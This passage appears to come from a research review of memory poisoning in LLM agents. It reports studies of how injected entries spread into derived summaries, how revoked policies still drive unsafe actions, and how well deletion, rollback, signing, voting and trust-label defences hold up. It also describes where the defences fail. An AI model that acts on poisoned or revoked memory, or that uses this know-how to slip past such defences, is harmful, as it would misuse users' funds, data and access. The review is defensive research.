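| Memory system | Poison entered the store | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks with the attacker's behaviour | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

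When the poison was not optimised, the attacker's behaviour appeared in 8–21% of later tasks. The agent did not always follow the poison it retrieved. When GLM-5.3-Flash replaced GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta supplied the optimised poison in every later session, but the agent followed it in only 15% of tasks.

An investigator who checks only one part of a memory system can miss the poison. In one Graphiti run, the store held the exact poisoned text, but the search returned extracted facts that omitted it. In one Memora example, the search matched a harmless fact, and a link from that fact brought the poisoned session into the prompt, so checking only the matching facts would have revealed nothing wrong.

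### Original and propagated entries

To trace the spread, Yang and colleagues compared the store before and after the session in which the poison arrived. They classed poisoned entries as original if that session created or changed them, and as propagated if they came from later sessions. Propagated entries included previously harmless ones that the system had rewritten to contain the poison. The first three columns of figures below divide up the sessions that retrieved any poison. The last column, calculated from the published rates, covers all later sessions.

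| Memory system | Original entries only | Both | Propagated entries only | All later sessions that retrieved a propagated entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37% | 50% | 13% | 59% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 20% | 18% | 11% |
| Letta | 46% | 53% | 1% | 39% |
| Mem0 | 54% | 42% | 4% | 33% |
| Memora | 48% | 40% | 12% | 49% |

Propagated entries appeared in 37% of poisoned retrievals for Graphiti, 46% for Mem0, 52% for Memora, 54% for Letta and 63% for A-MEM. With the unoptimised text, they appeared in 18–40%.

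These figures suggest that if an investigator deleted only the original entries and nothing else changed, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that had retrieved poison would still retrieve some. This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues did not delete anything. The true share could be higher, because deleting an entry frees a place in the search results that another poisoned entry could fill. It could be much lower if the investigator deleted the entries before the agent had written anything based on them.

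The benchmark results don't show how often the agent misbehaved when it retrieved only propagated entries. In all five systems, optimisation increased both the share of propagated entries and the share of poisoned retrievals that led to the attacker's behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned memories may make an instruction look like an established requirement. Misbehaviour may also increase propagation, since an agent that obeys the instruction produces a record of having done so.

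### After a long ordinary history

The 31 trajectories with a long history tested whether a fuller store dilutes the poison. In these, the memory system processed an average of 48 ordinary conversations, or about 500 messages, before the first task. The table compares them with trajectories on the same mixed-domain tasks without the history. Both sets used optimised poison.

| Memory system | Sessions that retrieved poison, without and with history | Tasks affected, without and with history | Trajectories affected, without and with history |
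|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70%, 38% | 8.2%, 4.7% | 47%, 31% |
| Graphiti | 13%, 5% | 2.7%, 1.5% | 25%, 13% |
| Letta | 56%, 8% | 14.3%, 0% | 38%, 0% |
| Mem0 | 38%, 19% | 6.4%, 2.6% | 32%, 22% |
| Memora | 74%, 44% | 8.4%, 5.3% | 60%, 45% |

The decline resembles the dilution that Gao and colleagues found in longer histories, and Yang and colleagues also attribute it to competition in retrieval. In Letta, the existing memories may have kept the poison out of the core blocks that go into every prompt. But a single poisoned observation affected nearly half of the Memora trajectories at least once.

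After the last task, the experimenters also tested recall of the earlier, ordinary conversations by asking a question about them. Poisoning lowered accuracy in A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 but had no significant effect in Letta or Memora. The test used only 31 different questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Cross-talk is an unlikely cause because adding one item barely affects an SDM that already holds hundreds. Propagated entries may have taken up places in the search results, or the memory system may have altered legitimate entries while processing the poison. The published results do not show which of these explanations is correct.

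### Revoked records that the agent still uses

Stores such as Graphiti mark outdated facts instead of deleting them, so even a recorded decision to withdraw an entry may have no effect. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such marks keep the record from reaching the agent in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*.

The study gave five memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement, then asked the agent an ordinary question with a safe and an unsafe answer. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a software deployment after a single review and the new policy forbade it. The outdated records were the user's own policies, not an attacker's text, so the study is evidence about clean-up rather than injection. One of the nine scenarios was closer to poisoning because the outdated record was a revoked instruction to grant access. Agents followed that instruction in 64% of trials.

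By default, Graphiti returned the revoked record in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same only when researchers switched off its filter for expired records. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. They never took it when the search excluded records marked as revoked. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text did not show which fact was outdated.

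A filter of this kind needs a mark to act on, and in these trials the researchers had written the mark themselves. When they instead supplied plain text announcing the new policy, Graphiti marked the old one in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six. Mem0 and two other systems, langmem and cognee, never marked it. Zep also doesn't expose the mark to the application, so the application can't filter by it. If an owner only tells the agent that the invoice preference is wrong, the old record may stay unmarked.

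In Graphiti, Shen and colleagues then stored the agent's decision from runs in which it had chosen the unsafe action. New agents worked on three related tasks with the filter for revoked records switched on. When the researchers stored the decision as an explicit record, these agents acted unsafely in 72%, 80% and 83% of runs on the three tasks. The filter removed the old policy but not the decision based on it, which counted as current in the store.

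The effect was much smaller when the decision went through Graphiti's ordinary processing. Graphiti kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. The unsafe rates were 8%, 8% and 13%. But the agent acted unsafely on the first task in 19 of the 22 runs where an active record of the decision remained. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether an application deliberately saves what its agents decide.

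A second agent that reads the same store is not an independent check. In another test without the filter, one agent carried out a task and a second separately reviewed which action the policy required. When the first agent had acted unsafely, the reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 96% of cases, compared with 82% when the first agent had stored nothing. So the revoked policy caused most of the agreement, and the derived record added to it. Applying the filter to every agent's search reduced unsafe actions to zero.

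### Deleting everything made from a record

The most direct remedy is to delete the whole dependency closure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, define it for a set D of records to forget as

Dep(D) = all derived records v that a chain of dependencies connects to some record in D

The system first blocklists the identifiers of the records in D, which removes them from search results at once. It then follows the dependencies to summaries, reflections and entries in a knowledge graph. Each entry has a count of its dependency links to other entries. The system marks reflections as outdated, lowers the counts of shared entries and deletes those whose count reaches zero. Finally, it deletes the original records and their embeddings.

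The extra work is modest. The system has to visit each dependent record, retrieve two or three times as many search candidates to make up for blocked ones, and periodically rebuild the search index. Keeping the dependency graph from the start takes more work.

In tests with medical exam questions, memory accuracy on the forgotten items fell from 78% to 14% on one collection, while accuracy on the retained items rose from 54% to 56%. On two other collections, accuracy on the forgotten items fell from 84% to 30% and from 68% to 26%, while accuracy on the retained items fell by at most two points.

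Wang and colleagues also compared their method with deleting only the target records. After that deletion, the agent still answered 88% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 71% for their method and 72% for a memory rebuilt from the remaining data. But the 71% matches their result for the full method, which also retrained the model, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of following dependencies.

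The retraining addresses a problem called backflow. A model's weights may still contain a fact deleted from memory, so the model may repeat it in an answer and write it into memory again. Conversely, a record left in memory may return the fact to the weights when someone later trains the model on the agent's conversations. The system first cleans the records, then trains the model to answer questions about the deleted facts as a randomly initialised model would, while preserving its answers to other questions.

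On the first collection, the original agent correctly answered 89% of the questions to be forgotten. Cleaning only the records reduced this to 86%, retraining only the model to 74%, and doing both to 73%. Most of the reduction came from retraining, which is unsurprising because the model had probably already learned these medical facts. An invented invoice preference would be in the weights only if someone had trained the model on it, so cleaning the records should matter more in an ordinary poisoning case.

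Poison can also return without passing through the weights. If the outsider's email is still in the inbox, the agent may read it again and store the preference a second time. A blocklist of record identifiers would not stop this, because the new entry would have a new identifier.

The closure is only as complete as the recorded dependencies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss information that passes between agents through a shared knowledge graph. In their survey of graph memories, Nguyen and colleagues say that how reliably deletions can be passed on to derived records is an open question. They give the example of a claim in a user's profile that remains active after someone deletes the interaction supporting it.

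### Records with clean and poisoned sources

In the example, the billing summary combines the true billing date with the false instruction. Under the formal definition of the closure, the system deletes the summary because one of its sources is bad, but under the reference counts it can keep a shared entry like this one because another source is good.

| Treatment of the billing summary | True billing date in the summary | False instruction in the summary |
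|---|---|---|
| Delete it with the closure | Lost | Removed |
| Keep it because a clean source remains | Kept | Kept |
| Write it again from the clean sources | Kept | Removed |

Deleting the summary causes collateral damage, as premise 4 predicts, but here the damage occurs because a model merged two statements into one text, not because two records share storage places. If the owner's original note about the billing date still exists, the agent can use that. If the system discarded the note after summarising it, the deletion removes the only copy of the date.

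Keeping the entry is reasonable if it is something like a graph node that represents the owner, since the node itself contains nothing false, but keeping it is unsafe if it is a text that repeats the poisoned content.

Rewriting the summary preserves the most, but it requires the clean sources, a record of which they were, and another model call. The new summary may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the poison, because a language model doesn't always summarise the same notes in the same way.

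The problem grows when a store has several levels of summaries. In a hypothetical store, 500 notes feed 50 summaries of ten notes each, which feed five broader summaries, which feed one user profile. A single poisoned note has three records in its closure, one at each level. But the profile also draws on the 499 clean notes, so deleting the closure removes the agent's whole overview of the user. Ten poisoned notes scattered at random would affect about 15 of the 56 derived records. The system could write those 15 again if all the notes were still available, but otherwise the loss would be permanent.

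Deleting a profile can remove otherwise unrelated facts about a person, whereas erasure in an SDM mainly harms items at nearby addresses.

### Going back to a snapshot

Rollback avoids the search for derived records. The operator restores a copy of the store from before the poisoning, which removes every later record, whether or not anyone knew it was poisoned. It also removes all legitimate records from that period. An agent that saves 20 entries a day and is poisoned three weeks before anyone notices would lose about 420 entries.

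The operator can recover some of these by reprocessing the later conversations without the hostile email. This resembles using a write log to subtract an entry from an SDM, but it is slower and less exact. The memory system has to call its language model again for each session, and the old conversations may also contain the poison. If the agent reported last week that it had copied the invoices to the outside address, that report is in the transcript and could enter the memory again. Restoring the store also doesn't retrieve invoices that have already been sent.

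Versioned stores make snapshots easier. Nguyen and colleagues describe Kumiho, which never changes old revisions and uses movable tags to mark the active one. Normal searches leave out deprecated memories unless someone asks for them. Moving the tags restores an earlier state, but the poisoned revisions stay in the store, so safety depends on every search using the tags. Shen and colleagues show how easily a single retrieval setting can undo this protection.

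Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* calls it "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of an agent's stored state and also lists it as a new attack surface. For instance, an attacker who could trigger a rollback might bring back an entry that the owner had deleted.

### Recording the origin at the moment of writing

The remedies so far begin after the poison has spread. Two proposals from June 2026 instead attach evidence of origin to each entry when the system writes it.

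In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a trusted server signs each entry using a secret key and the entry's content, session and time. The memory system ignores entries without a valid signature. In 15 invented company scenarios, this reduced the success rate of entries inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. The signed log also lets an operator find and roll back an attacker's writes.

A signature shows only that an entry came through the approved route. If the agent reads a hostile email and saves a false preference from it, the server signs that preference like any other entry. The server also signs every record derived from that preference.

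Sharma therefore adds a vote. For each request, the system retrieves 20 candidate entries and draws five at random, and the model answers from those five. The system does this five times, has a second model judge each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and returns an answer from the most common group. One poisoned entry among 20 appears in a quarter of the draws on average and has a 10.4% chance of appearing in three or more of the five, which is the upper limit on the attack's success rate if the judge makes no mistakes. When an attacker got the agent to write the poison itself, the full defence reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials.

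The limit rises quickly with the number of poisoned entries, to 40% for two and 68% for three. Sharma was considering entries planted by an attacker, but derived records should count the same way. A false preference that has already produced a log and a summary could remove most of the protection. The vote also takes ten model calls per request instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. Changing the secret key invalidates all older memories.

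In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), a monitor labels each entry by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Anything made from an untrusted entry inherits the untrusted label, however harmless the new text looks. In the example, the invoice log, the procedure and the billing summary would all be labeled untrusted because the email was.

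The agent can still use untrusted entries to inform an answer, including any derived records left in the store, but it can't make a payment, send a message or change settings based on them alone. If the recipient's address comes from an untrusted entry, the agent may proceed only if two independent trusted sources support the address or the user approves that specific action.

Louck tested the design on eight models against three ways of disguising an entry's origin. The agent might summarise the hostile text in its own words, a trusted tool might repeat it, or several planted entries might appear to confirm one another. These attacks succeeded 68% of the time both without a defence and against a filter that judged content. They succeeded 47% of the time against a system that tracked which entry came from which but trusted entries of unclear origin. With inherited labels, none of 576 attempts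 succeeded. A stricter version of the tracking system, which blocked entries of unclear origin, stopped disguise by summary, but 74% of the attacks through a trusted tool still worked, and the system also blocked legitimate actions.

The monitor keeps the labels outside the memory system, so they survive changes to the text. In a test on Mem0, which rewrites and merges entries, attacks succeeded in half of the 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both conditions.

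Part of the burden falls on the user, who must confirm any important action based on outside information that lacks two trusted sources. Merged records add to this burden because a true detail in the billing summary is also labeled untrusted, so the user may have to confirm something the owner had already told the agent.

The protection also depends on correct labels. When Louck let an attacker control two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The tracking may also miss an address that the model pieces together from several fragments in its prompt. The rule covers only actions, so a poisoned entry can still bias what the agent tells the user, such as which supplier it recommends.

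Neither design removes the need to withdraw records. Shen and colleagues point out that the outdated policies in their paper would pass a check of origin, because the user wrote them.
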